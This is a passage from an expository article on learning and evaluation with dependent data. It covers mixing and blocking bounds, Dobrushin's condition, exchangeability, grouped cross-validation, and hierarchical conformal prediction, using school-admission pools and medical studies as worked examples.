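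Ranking does make errors cluster. In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants for 100 places, a fixed threshold of 0.90 mislabels 7.6 applicants on average. In any given year, all the errors are on the same side of the cutoff, so their number has a standard deviation of about 5.7, compared with about 2.7 if they were independent. The design effect is therefore about 4. But 5.7 errors are only 0.6% of the pool, and this percentage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, to 0.06% in a pool of 100,000.

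### Conditions that a whole pool shares

The quota alone thus does little harm to averaging, because its effects fade as the pool grows, but the effects of differences between pools remain. When the same programme's pool shrank from 1,000 to 667 applicants, the fixed threshold's error rate rose from about 0.8% to about 5%. With a thousand times as many applicants and places, the first error rate would fall almost to zero, but the second would still be about 5%.

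An unusually easy exam, a change in who applies or a new committee can have the same effect. Each changes the error rate for everyone in the pool at once, which produces the positive correlation in the ten-pool example. Doubling every pool in that example from 1,000 to 2,000 applicants would lower the standard error only from 0.0163 to 0.0161. Adding an eleventh pool of 1,000 instead would lower it to 0.0155 and require only a tenth as many new records.

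## Guarantees when dependence is weak or fades

The calculations for ten admission pools treated the pools as independent, but pools from successive years usually aren't. One committee may serve for several years, and in Sahoo and Wager's model applicants respond to last year's cutoff. Still, the pool twenty years from now probably depends little on this year's. Several guarantees require that dependence fade in this way, and others require only a limit on how much each unit can influence the rest.

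### Mixing

A sequence is mixing if events far apart in time are nearly independent. One common measure, the β-mixing coefficient, appears in Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition*, as

β(k) = sup over t of E[ sup over A of | P(A | everything up to time t) − P(A) | ]

where A ranges over events at time t + k or later. So β(k) is the most that knowing the past can change the probability of something at least k steps ahead, averaged over possible pasts. For independent data it is always 0.

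Suppose a driving-test centre records 10,000 tests in order. The roads are busy half the time and quiet otherwise, with a 10% chance of changing from one state to the other between consecutive tests. If the roads are busy now, the chance that they are busy k tests later is ½ + ½ · 0.8ᵏ. If nothing else links the tests, the mixing coefficient β(k) is at most ½ · 0.8ᵏ, which is about 0.05 after 10 tests and 0.0006 after 30.

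### Blocking, step by step

Bin Yu's 1994 blocking argument turns such a sequence into nearly independent data. Yu divides the m rows into 2μ consecutive blocks of a rows each, so that 2μa = m, and sets every other block aside, leaving μ blocks separated by gaps of a rows.

We then replace these blocks one at a time with independent copies with the same distribution. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most β(a), and after μ − 1 replacements all the blocks are independent. The average loss in each block lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the μ block averages.

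The blocks set aside get the same treatment. If the average over all the rows flatters the model by ε, the average over at least one of the two halves does too, so the two failure probabilities add up:

P( R(f) − R̂(f) ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2με²) + 2(μ − 1) · β(a)

Mehryar Mohri and Afshin Rostamizadeh extended this argument to whole classes of models, adding a complexity term for μ independent examples. For one fixed model and the 10,000 driving tests, the result depends on the block length:

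| Rows per block | Blocks in each half | Probability lost to leftover dependence | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 0.75 | no guarantee |
| 40 | 125 | 0.016 | 0.128 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.0014 | 0.136 |
| 100 | 50 | almost 0 | 0.192 |

Longer blocks reduce the remaining dependence but leave fewer blocks. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) describes the same trade-off in terms of an effective sample size that the analyst picks. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) applies a simpler version to neural networks that process sequences, keeping one example out of every d + 1. The B examples that remain are within (B − 1) · β(d + 1) of being independent.

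With the best block length in the table, 10,000 rows are equivalent to only 125 independent ones, and the margin is ten times the 0.012 for independent data. That margin is pessimistic. Even if the state of the roads alone decided whether the model erred, losses k tests apart would have a correlation of 0.8ᵏ. The design effect would be 1 + 2(0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 9, so the rows would be equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones. Blocking gives a much lower count because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a block average, which allows for the possibility that all the rows in a block are copies of one another.

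### Fading with distance in a network

House prices and opinions in a social network have no natural order in time, but their dependence may fade with distance. Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies*, combine mixing with dependency graphs to cover such data. Take the difference between the model's risk and its loss on one example. Their condition limits the expected value of this difference to φ_d, given the results of all examples at least d steps away in the graph. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model fixed in advance then satisfies

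R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + φ_d + √( χ_d · ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

for the best choice of d. Here χ_d is the number of groups needed to split the examples so that any two in the same group are at least d steps apart. (As in Janson's inequality, the exact bound uses a fractional version.) Janson's setting is the special case in which dependence stops entirely beyond a fixed distance.

The margin depends a lot on the shape of the network. Houses along one street need d groups. Houses on a square grid need at most d², since we can cut the grid into d-by-d squares and put houses in the same position within their squares into one group. Suppose there are 10,000 houses and φ_d = 2⁻ᵈ, which halves with every step. At 95% confidence, the smallest margin is 0.039 for the street (at d = 8) and 0.089 for the grid (at d = 6).

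To get a guarantee that covers a trained model, Abélès and colleagues imagine a player who chooses a distribution over models for each example in turn, using only data from at least d steps away. The resulting bound has an extra term that grows as the distribution produced by training moves further from one fixed in advance.

Abélès and colleagues note that the bound can't be improved when the graph consists of separate groups in which every unit is linked to every other. Even then, an analyst can sometimes get a better guarantee by discarding data. If half of the n examples are independent and the other half all depend on one another, the bound is useless for the average over all the data, but discarding the dependent half leaves n/2 independent examples.

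### Dobrushin's condition

Dagan and colleagues study data on networks in which dependence may not fade with distance at all. They use a condition that Roland Dobrushin introduced in statistical physics in 1968. Fix the values of all examples except i and j, change example j, and measure how far the probabilities for example i move. The largest possible movement is the influence of j on i, written I(j→i). Dobrushin's condition is that the total influence on any one example stays below 1:

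α = max over i of Σ I(j→i) < 1, where the sum runs over all j other than i

Suppose each voter in a town has ten friends, and no friend's vote can shift her probability of voting for a party by more than 8 percentage points. If only friends influence her, α is at most 0.8, however large the town is. The limit of 1 matters because some distributions with α only slightly above 1 are extremely dependent.

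For a model fixed in advance, the condition gives

P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−(1 − α)nε²/2)

With 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, the margin is 0.038 for α = 0.5 and 0.086 for α = 0.9. The proof accounts for some of this margin, since even α = 0 gives 0.027, twice the two-sided margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

Dagan and colleagues prove that any class with a finite VC dimension remains learnable under Dobrushin's condition. Compared with independent data, the number of examples needed to get within ε of the best model grows only by logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on α. Their learner builds its model from a small subset of k training examples. Fixing those k examples changes on average at most kα/(1 − α) of the others. With k = 20, α = 0.5 and 10,000 training examples, that is at most 20 on average, so the rest of the data still give a nearly fair test of the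 model.

This doesn't guarantee uniform convergence, which ordinary ERM relies on. Dagan and colleagues could not prove uniform convergence under Dobrushin's condition, but they prove it under a stronger condition that measures influence by ratios of probabilities and requires the total to be below one half. The introduction to their paper gives the limit as 1, but the theorem needs one half. Under this stronger condition, the guarantee is weaker than for independent data by only a constant factor.

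The paper also compares this result with blocking, on a sequence where the dependence between two examples k steps apart shrinks only slightly faster than 1/k. For a class of VC dimension h, blocking needs a number of examples proportional to h²/(δε⁴), ignoring logarithms. The paper's bound needs (h + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to a constant. Halving the error ε therefore takes 16 times as much data with blocking and 4 times as much under the paper's bound.

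### When the loss of sample size is real

Blocking reduces the effective sample size for dependent data even when the dependence does no harm. *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2020) shows when this reduction is unavoidable for linear regression. The rows of data come from a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain's mixing time τ is the number of steps until its distribution is within ¼ of its long-run form, wherever it started. For the roads at the test centre, τ is 4.

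With T independent rows, d features and noise of variance σ², the best achievable excess squared error is about σ²d/T. Bresler and colleagues prove that if the noise may depend on the features, no algorithm can guarantee better than about τσ²d/T. They construct two chains that are very likely to produce identical data but have different best formulas. A method that uses only one row in every τ or so achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

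If the noise is independent from row to row and of the features, the rate σ²d/T is achievable again, because independent errors average out. Weighing the same person fifty times gives a precise average if the scale makes a fresh random error each time, but is no better than weighing her once if the error comes from shoes she always wears. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each row, can still lose a factor of τ when its step size is constant. Whatever the noise, the error left over from a poor starting guess also shrinks about τ times more slowly in the worst case.

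*Learning with little mixing* (Ziemann and Tu, 2022) extends these guarantees to nonlinear models. The result requires that the model class contains the true relation, that the noise averages zero given the past, and, roughly, that no model in the class differs from the truth only on very rare examples. Under these conditions, least squares learns at the same rate as from independent data, up to a constant, after an initial period that depends on the mixing time.

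Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, dropped the assumption that the class contains the true relation. They kept the blocks but replaced Hoeffding's inequality with refinements of Bernstein's, which uses the variance of a block's sum as well as its range. A sum of 50 independent losses has 50 times the range of a single loss but only about 7 times the standard deviation. If an analyst uses blocks of 50 on a million rows that are in fact independent, and each loss has variance 0.16, Hoeffding's inequality for blocks gives a margin of 0.0087 at 95% confidence, while Bernstein's gives 0.0016. With 10,000 rows, the margins are 0.087 and 0.034, because the part of Bernstein's bound that depends on block length is still large at that sample size.

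This result is consistent with the lower bound from Bresler and colleagues. If the errors persist through a block, as with the shoes, the variance of the block's sum is large and the result's upper bound grows accordingly. The result covers square loss, so it doesn't directly improve guarantees for a classifier's error rate.

Recent work extends these results to more algorithms:

- *Online Regularized Learning Algorithms in RKHS with β- and φ-Mixing Sequences* (2025) studies models that update after every example. Its error bound is the bound for independent data plus a separate term for dependence.
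- Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, prove that deep neural networks trained by gradient descent come arbitrarily close to the best possible rate for independent data when β(k) shrinks exponentially.
- Shen, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *SGD with Dependent Data*, don't require mixing or a fixed distribution of features. Stochastic gradient descent for linear regression still reaches the rate for independent data, provided that the features and the noise each average zero given the past.

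### Which processes allow learning at all

All these results rely on an assumption about the data to prove that learning works. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, instead asked which processes allow at least one learner to succeed. In his setting, the features X₁, X₂, … may follow any random process, and each label is a fixed but unknown function of the features, Y = f\*(X). A learner succeeds if its long-run average loss tends to zero as the training data grow, whatever f\* is.

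Many dependent processes qualify. For example, a process qualifies if the share of examples falling in any given region converges over time. Stationary processes, whose joint probabilities don't change over time, meet this condition by the ergodic theorem.

Hanneke proved that in inductive learning, where the model is final once training ends, no single rule succeeds on every process where success is possible. Such a rule does exist if the learner can keep adjusting to the features of new cases without seeing their labels, as an admissions office could when it has this year's applications but hasn't yet made its decisions. Hanneke also showed that no statistical test can reliably tell from the data whether a process is learnable, so the analyst has to assume it.

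In online learning, the correct label arrives after each prediction. Hanneke left this case open and offered prizes of $5,000 and $1,000 for its two main questions. Blanchard (2022) answered both in *Universal Online Learning*. A process is learnable online exactly when, however we divide the feature space into countably many regions, the number of regions visited in the first T steps grows more slowly than T. If every example landed in a new region, past labels would not help predict the next one.

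One simple rule, due to Blanchard, succeeds on all these processes. Like the usual nearest-neighbour rule, it copies the label of the most similar past example, but it deletes each example after using it twice. The usual rule fails on some of these processes because it can use a few misleading examples repeatedly.

These results allow f\* to be any function. Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, restrict f\* to a given class of yes-or-no rules. They characterise which classes are learnable under every process, and which have one learning rule that works whenever learning is possible. One of their examples, the class of thresholds, which accept every number at or above some fixed cutoff, has only the first property. For any process of scores, some learning rule learns the cutoff, but no single learning rule does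 so for all processes.

### Pools, years and moving cutoffs

Dependence cannot fade with distance inside an admission pool, because all applicants are one step apart in the graph. Suppose 1,000 people enter a pure lottery for 100 places, and a model predicts the winners before the draw. At d = 1, the graph-mixing bound must account for the last result being determined by the other 999, which makes φ₁ as large as the model's error rate. From d = 2 onwards, each applicant needs a separate group, so the bound is no better than Janson's.

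Dobrushin's condition also fails. If exactly 99 of the other 998 applicants have won, then exactly one of the remaining two must win, so the outcome of one determines the outcome of the other. The influence between any two applicants is therefore 1, and the total influence on each is 999, when the condition requires it to be below 1. But averages in such a lottery settle at least about as fast as they would for independent applicants, as the hypergeometric calculation showed. These conditions are sufficient for good averages but far from necessary, so we can conclude little from their failure under a quota.

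Fading dependence is a more natural assumption across years. Suppose a programme's conditions are either easy or hard, with a 25% chance of changing each year. Conditions k years apart then have a correlation of 0.5ᵏ, and twenty years of records are about as informative as seven independent years. The blocking bound for twenty years is above 1 for every block length, and reducing the margin to 0.1 would take more than 5,500 years of records.

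Dependence may also plausibly fade between separate markets, such as schools in distant towns with few applicants in common. The number of markets then determines the precision, as the number of pools did. Fading is less plausible between programmes that share applicants and lottery numbers, as New York's do.

A moving cutoff is a bigger problem, because most of these theorems assume that every example has the same distribution. Shen and colleagues let the features change, but require the same weights to link features to labels throughout. Hanneke and Blanchard allow almost any sequence of features, but require the same features to always have the same label. An applicant's record that succeeds one year and fails the next breaks this rule. Treating the whole pool as the input would satisfy the rule, but the programme would then gain only one labelled example a year, and Blanchard's guarantee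 doesn't include the number needed.

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, calculates what changing conditions cost when there are two kinds of period, calm and crisis. If crises make up a share π of the training data and a share p of the future, then

future risk − training risk = (p − π) · (risk in a crisis − risk in a calm period)

The earlier fixed threshold misclassified about 0.8% of applicants in pools of 1,000 and 5% in pools of 667. If a tenth of recorded years had the smaller pool but half of future years will, the future error rate will be about 1.7 percentage points higher than the recorded one. Collecting more records with the same mix doesn't shrink this gap.

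Poudel tested a penalty based on this formula on 25 years of stock-market indices. When he calculated it from the share of crisis periods that actually followed, it had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the gap between training and later performance. When he estimated it from the training data alone, the correlation was not significant, because he could learn from those data what a crisis looked like but not when the next one would come.

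## What test scores measure when units share a pool

Most analysts judge a finished model by its error on held-out data rather than by bounds like these, and they treat that error as a forecast of the model's error on new data. When units share a pool, the accuracy of that forecast depends on which rows they hold out.

### Three error rates for one model

Suppose the programme has 1,000 applicants for 100 places, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a first-year cutoff of 0.90. An analyst shuffles the 1,000 records, fits a threshold to 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. The training records narrow the cutoff to the gap between two neighbouring scores, and test applicants rarely fall inside it. On average, the threshold mislabels about 0.2 of the 200 test applicants, an error rate of 0.1%.

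The same threshold does worse on the next year's applicants, as calculated earlier. It mislabels about 0.8% of them if 1,000 similar people apply. If only 667 apply and the cutoff falls to 0.85, it mislabels 5% and misses a third of those who get in.

| What the error rate describes | Example | Error of the 0.90 threshold | Test that estimates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of the same pool | The first year's other applicants | 0.1% | Hold out random rows |
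| A new pool of the same kind | 1,000 new applicants for 100 places | 0.8% | Hold out whole pools |
| A pool from changed conditions | 667 new applicants for 100 places | 5% | Hold out pools from such conditions, if any exist |

The random split correctly measures the error within the same pool, which is the number some people need. An archivist who had lost a fifth of the first year's decision letters could use this threshold to fill the gaps and make almost no mistakes. But an applicant in the following year would be wrong to rely on the 0.1% error rate.

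### Why a pool's average settles on its own value

Vovk (2025) points out in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* that putting a dataset in random order makes it exchangeable. This is why a random split works, since the held-out rows are then exchangeable with the training rows, whatever process produced them. But the split is limited to the rows in the file, because shuffling does not make rows outside the file resemble those inside it.

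A theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti describes what exchangeable data can look like. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable, it behaves as if someone had first drawn a distribution Q at random, once, and then drawn every unit independently from Q:

P(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ Q(z₁) · … · Q(zₙ) μ(dQ)

Here μ is the distribution from which Q is drawn. In the copied coin toss, Q is either "always 0" or "always 1". According to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), de Finetti meant exchangeability to express what an observer knows, not a physical property of the data. An analyst with no dates on the records may treat rows from ten years as exchangeable, while one who knows the years has reason not to.

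In admissions, Q stands for the conditions that a whole pool shares, such as the exam, the committee and the ratio of places to applicants. As the pool grows, a model's average loss approaches its expected loss under that year's Q. In the earlier example of ten pools, error rates varied around 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one pool's rate is 27%, testing on more applicants from that pool brings the measured error rate closer to 27%, but it can't show that the average across pools is 20%.

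Pestov (2010) notes in *Predictive PAC learnability* that no interesting class of models is PAC learnable from every exchangeable sequence, since such a sequence may repeat one example forever. He therefore changes the target to the error on the next unit, given the units already seen. Every class that is learnable from independent data in the usual way is then also learnable from exchangeable data, but the guarantee requires more examples. For a class of VC dimension 2, an error of at most 10% and 95% confidence, the standard bound requires about 1,240 independent examples, and Pestov's requires about 2,800 exchangeable ones.

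Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, removed the extra error by choosing a different target, the long-run error on the continuation of the training sequence. They argue that this error matters to a realistic learner, because an average over other values of Q includes conditions the learner will never encounter. Their argument is convincing when Q stays fixed, but an admissions office encounters a new value of Q with each year's conditions.

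Shalizi and Kontorovich also show why the mixing bounds can't help here. If Q has two equally likely values, the mixing coefficient β(k) never falls below one half, however large k is, because the early data always reveal which Q applies to the later data.

De Finetti's theorem fails for finite sequences, and real pools are finite. Vovk's example is the numbers 1 to N in random order. This sequence is exchangeable, but independent draws rarely produce N different values (for N = 7, the chance is at most 0.6%). Similarly, a lottery with a quota of 100 places for 1,000 people always has 100 winners, whereas independent draws with a 10% chance each give exactly 100 winners only about 4% of the time. The lottery's labels are also negatively correlated, which no mixture of independent sequences can reproduce. The theorem still holds approximately for a small sample from a large pool.

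### What the Hoeffding bound is centred on

A version of Hoeffding's inequality holds for exchangeable data of any length, but it bounds the distance to a different number. Suppose a pool has N exchangeable losses between 0 and 1, and an analyst sees n of them. As Barber (2024), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables*, sets out,

P( average of the n losses seen − average of all N losses ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

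The right-hand side is the same as for independent data, but the left-hand side is centred on this pool's actual average instead of the expected loss R(f) used in the classical inequality. The statement would be false for the copied coin toss if it were centred on R(f), because the average there always differs from its expected value by one half. The gap from the pool's own average is zero, because every entry equals that average.

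Suppose an analyst tests a fixed model on 2,000 applicants drawn at random from a pool of 10,000. Serfling's sharper version of the bound puts the measured error rate within 2.7 percentage points of the rate for the whole pool, with 95% confidence. If pools vary as in the ten-pool example, the difference between this pool's rate and a new pool's has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Testing all 10,000 applicants would eliminate the sampling error within this pool but would not reduce the variation between pools.

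Barber's main results cover weighted sums, which matter when an analyst compares two groups within a pool. For example, the difference between women's and men's error rates is a weighted sum in which one group's weights are negative, and the bound for independent data can then fail. Barber's corrected bound multiplies the squared margin by a factor that depends only on the pool size, N. The factor is largest, at 2, for a pool of two, and is about 1.007 for a pool of 1,000.

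### Splitting by pool or by year

To estimate the error on a new pool, an analyst has to keep all of a pool's rows on the same side of the split between training and test data. With ten pools, analysts usually train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every pool has been the test set. This is a form of cross-validation in which each pool is a fold, or held-out part of the data. In the ten-pool example, the average of the ten error rates has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

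Splitting by year is stricter than leave-one-pool-out testing because the analyst trains only on earlier pools and tests on a later one, as a real forecaster must. If conditions drift, leave-one-pool-out testing can hide part of the drift because its training data can include years after the test year.

The ten error rates are also worth reading separately, because their average can hide a pool with a much higher rate. If nine pools had 1,000 applicants and one had 667, the 0.90 threshold would misclassify about 0.8% of applicants in nine tests and 5% in the tenth, for an average of 1.2%. If no past pool was small, no split of the records can show the 5% error rate. An analyst who knows the programme's rule can instead apply it to altered pools, as Dong and colleagues did with their simulator.

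Splitting by row can also make a good model look worse than it is. Suppose a top-q model reproduces the programme's ranking exactly, so it makes no mistakes on a whole pool. An analyst who tests it on a random 200 of the 1,000 applicants might scale the quota down to 20 places. But the number of accepted applicants among those 200 varies around 20 with a standard deviation of 3.8, so the model will appear to mislabel about 3 of the 200, or 1.5%.

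### How large the gaps are in practice

Clear recent measurements come from medicine, where one person often supplies many rows and so acts as a pool. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) cut recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG) from 33 patients with depression and 30 healthy people into 8,267 two-second segments, then trained a classifier to detect depression. They measured its performance by the AUC, the chance that it scores a random segment from a patient above a random segment from a healthy person.

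The AUC was 0.9996 with a random split of segments and 0.939 when all of a person's segments stayed on one side of the split. The classifier thus misordered about 4 in 10,000 pairs under the random split and about 610 under the split by person. Each person contributed about 130 segments with the same diagnosis, so a classifier could score well on the random split by recognising the person. In a separate dataset of 15 people recorded four times over 199 days, Ugail and colleagues found that identity explained far more of the variation in such features than changes between sessions did.

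Average accuracy can be similar whether or not the training and test folds share participants. *Non-Contact Detection of Apnea-like Breathing Cessations Using Laser Speckle Pattern Analysis* reports tests of a sensor that detects pauses in breathing from reflected laser light. Accuracy was 87.0% when the folds mixed recordings from all participants and 84.9% when they held out whole participants. The paper cites the similar averages as evidence that the method is stable. But the standard deviation across folds was 3.0 points with mixed recordings and 11.6 with whole participants. In one fold, a participant with unusual signals lowered accuracy to 66.7%. For predicting how well the sensor will work on a new patient, that spread matters more than the two-point difference in the averages.

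Results from large grouped tests can also fall well short of earlier ones. In *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict blood pressure from 124,427 heart recordings of 7,412 people, keeping each person's recordings together when they split the data. The correlation between predicted and actual systolic pressure was 0.35, and the typical error was 12.6 mmHg, hardly better than guessing the average. A 2020 study of 1,711 intensive-care patients had reported a correlation of 0.88. Mousavi and colleagues warn that splitting by record inflates results. But the two studies also used different patients and devices, so the gap between their correlations doesn't measure the effect of the split alone.

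Grouping the rows doesn't prevent every leak. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* describes a test with one row per person, so no person could appear on both sides of the split. Measured performance still rose by an average of 8.72% across three datasets when the researchers used the held-out person's data to choose which features to keep. An admissions analyst would introduce the same leak by choosing features using all ten years of data before splitting by year.

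Many published results don't allow this kind of check. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson’s Disease Detection*, a meta-analysis of handwriting-based tests, found higher accuracy in studies that used cross-validation than in those with a single held-out set. Only four studies reported splitting by person, so leakage may explain some of the difference. Malik (2020) had already argued in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* that cross-validation is too optimistic when the model leaves out dependence between observations.

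In admissions, the closest comparison is Chiang and colleagues' simulator of New York's school match, whose accuracy fell by almost ten percentage points from one year to the next.

### When the model will meet the same groups again

A grouped split can overestimate the error if the model will work inside groups it already knows. Suppose a model predicts entrance-exam marks from school grades. The exam's difficulty varies from year to year, which shifts everyone's mark in a given year by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 5 marks across years. After accounting for that shift, individual marks vary around the model's prediction with a standard deviation of another 5. If examiners have marked a random half of this year's scripts, the model can learn this year's shift from them and predict the other half with a typical error of 5 marks. In a year with no marked scripts, the typical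 error is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. Splitting by year would therefore overestimate the error on this year's unmarked scripts by about 40%.

So the split between training and test data should match how people will use the model. *Region-Specific Information-Theoretic Feature Representation of Wearable Plantar Insole Signals*, a study of walking patterns in Parkinson's disease, treats tests by step cycle, by recording and by person as complementary, but warns that only tests by person are relevant to diagnosing someone new. A split within each patient's data better suits a device that follows one patient for years after an initial calibration, provided the test recordings come later than the training ones.

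Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show how to guarantee coverage within each known group by calibrating on only that group's past errors. This requires enough past errors from every group.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single guess with a set of plausible labels. The earlier version refitted the model for every candidate label. Split conformal prediction, the most common version, fits the model only once:

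1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set of n units, and fit the model f on the training set.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when label y looks odd for features x, such as the error |y − f(x)|, and compute it for each calibration unit.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the desired coverage. Call it T. For 90% coverage and 99 calibration units, T is the 90th smallest score.
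4. For a new unit, report every label whose score is at most T. With the error as the score, this is the range f(x) ± T.

The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as the earlier version. If the calibration units and the new unit are exchangeable, the new unit's score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 of the 100 scores. A poor model keeps this coverage, but its large errors make the ranges wide. In general, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1) when there are no ties.

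No step uses independence, so dependence within a pool does no harm if the calibration units are a random sample of the pool and the new unit is another of its members. This holds even under a quota. A choice function ignores the order of the files, so if the applicants are exchangeable, their pairs of features and labels are too. But if strong candidates tend to apply early, the early files aren't a random sample, and a programme that decides files as they arrive can't calibrate on them and expect 90% coverage for the late ones.

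Because the method relies only on exchangeability, it can't give a useful set at an error level below 1/(n + 1) with n calibration units, whereas methods that use independence sometimes can. But Vovk reports that the two approaches give similar sets for typical independent data.

In the exam example, calibrating on this year's marked scripts gives a 90% range of about ±8.2 marks for the unmarked ones. The exam's difficulty will change next year, so if the office keeps the same model and range, only about 66% of the new marks will fall inside it, averaged over possible pairs of years.

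### Prediction sets for a new pool

Coverage for a new pool requires the pools to be exchangeable. Data are hierarchically exchangeable if reordering the pools, or the units within any pool, leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The simplest method in this case is to pick one random unit from each calibration pool. These units and a unit from the new pool are exchangeable, so ordinary split conformal prediction works, but it discards nearly all the calibration data. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) introduces hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), which uses all the calibration data. HCP gives each of K calibration pools a weight of 1/(K + 1) and divides that weight equally among the pool's scores. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to the new pool, whose unseen scores HCP treats as infinite. T is the smallest score at which the accumulated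 weight reaches 1 − α.

The infinite scores make the method cautious when pools are few. As Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, explain, T is the percentile of the observed scores at level (1 − α)(K + 1)/K. With ten pools and a 90% target, that is the 99th percentile. For the exam marks, assuming a model that predicts from the long-run average difficulty and large pools, the ranges are roughly:

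| Calibration pools | Percentile of observed errors | Range for a new year's marks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | none is high enough | unlimited |
| 9 | largest error seen | depends on the worst case |
| 10 | 99th | ±18 |
| 20 | 94.5th | ±14 |
| 50 | 91.8th | ±12.3 |
| Very many | 90th | ±11.6 |

Adding applicants to each pool doesn't change the percentile. A 95% target needs at least 19 pools, and a 99% target needs 99. An office that trains its model on five of its ten years has only five left for calibration, so it can't get a finite 90% range.

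Lee and colleagues tested HCP in simulations with a target of 80% coverage, using half of the groups for training and half for calibration. With 20 groups of two units, HCP covered 85.5% of new labels, with ranges 5.4 wide on average. With 100 groups of five, it covered 81.3%, with ranges 3.8 wide. Ranges based on the true formula would have needed to be about 3.6 wide. A simpler method, which averages the groups' error distributions and leaves out the infinite scores, covered only 76.6% with 20 groups of two.

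Mallick and colleagues extend HCP to a new pool from which a few labels have already arrived. They use about half of these labels to adapt the model to the new pool and the rest for calibration. They don't know how large the new pool will become, so they use the size of a randomly chosen earlier pool. The infinite scores then represent only the part of the new pool still to come. If the chosen size is 100 and 90 labels have arrived, 45 go to adapting the model and 45 to calibration. The infinite scores for the remaining 10 take up 10/55, or 18%, of the new pool's weight instead of all of it.

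This extension assumes that a pool's size is unrelated to how its units behave. That may be reasonable for survey areas, but not for admissions with a fixed number of places, where a larger pool raises the cutoff. HCP itself allows size and behaviour to be related, as long as the pools are exchangeable.

Exchangeable pools can still give uneven coverage. The 90% target is an average over pools, so coverage could be full in nine years out of ten and zero in the tenth. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that with independent units, coverage from any one calibration set is likely to be close to the target. With 999 calibration units, its standard deviation is about 1 percentage point. Exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee this, because the calibration scores needn't settle near fixed values.

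A trend breaks the exchangeability of pools. If applications rise every year, the newest pool is always the largest, so its rank is no longer random. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe weighted versions of conformal prediction for cases where the mix of features changes but the relation between features and labels stays the same. Under a quota, a change in who applies changes that relation too, so even if past applicants were reweighted to resemble this year's, their labels would still depend on past cutoffs.

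## Models that take the whole pool as input

Past labels mislead a model only if it treats them as facts about individual applicants. Giving the model information about the other applicants too fixes this. The simplest models need one number from the pool, and the most general take every other applicant's record as input.

### A score and a fresh cutoff

The top-q model from the earlier sections scores each applicant in the pool X separately and accepts the q highest scores:

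f(x; X) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t(X), and 0 otherwise

where t(X) is the q-th highest score in the pool.

An analyst who trains on several years of records should let the cutoff vary during training too. Suppose the cutoff rose from 0.85 one year to 0.90 the next, so an applicant with 0.87 got in and a later one with 0.89 didn't. A logistic regression with one constant can't fit both labels, but one with a separate constant for each year can. The constants then account for the cutoffs, and the weights on the features describe only the ranking.

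One pool can be enough to train the model, but its labels record only which applicants were above the cutoff. If the cutoff falls from 0.90 to 0.80 next year, the order of applicants between those scores will matter. Last year's decisions contain no direct evidence of that order because the programme rejected everyone in that range. The model has to infer it from how grades and other features separated accepted applicants from rejected ones.

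The model's other limits are the ones already described: it can follow only one ranking, and it needs the complete pool.

### Running a known rule on many possible pools

If a programme publishes its rule, nobody has to learn it from data. An analyst can draw B plausible pools, add the applicant to each, run the rule, and count:

chance of x ≈ (number of pools in which x gets in) / B

New York's education department did this for the 2024–25 admissions round. Chalkbeat's *NYC Education Department developing tool to help applicants gauge high school admissions* (2024) reports that Clemence Idoux and Viola Corradini, two economists linked to Blueprint Labs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the tool with the department. According to NYC Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer*, the economists re-ran the previous year's match 1,000 times, with a small change each time to reflect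 natural variation in applications. For every combination of student characteristics, they counted the runs that ended in an offer from each programme. The city's application site shows each student a "high", "medium" or "low" chance, meaning about 99%, 50% and 1% respectively.

The tool uses no machine learning. Dong and colleagues point out that it avoids the problem they measured, because every run takes the other applicants into account. But it needs the rule, the number of seats and a good estimate of the applicant pool, and any of these inputs can be wrong.

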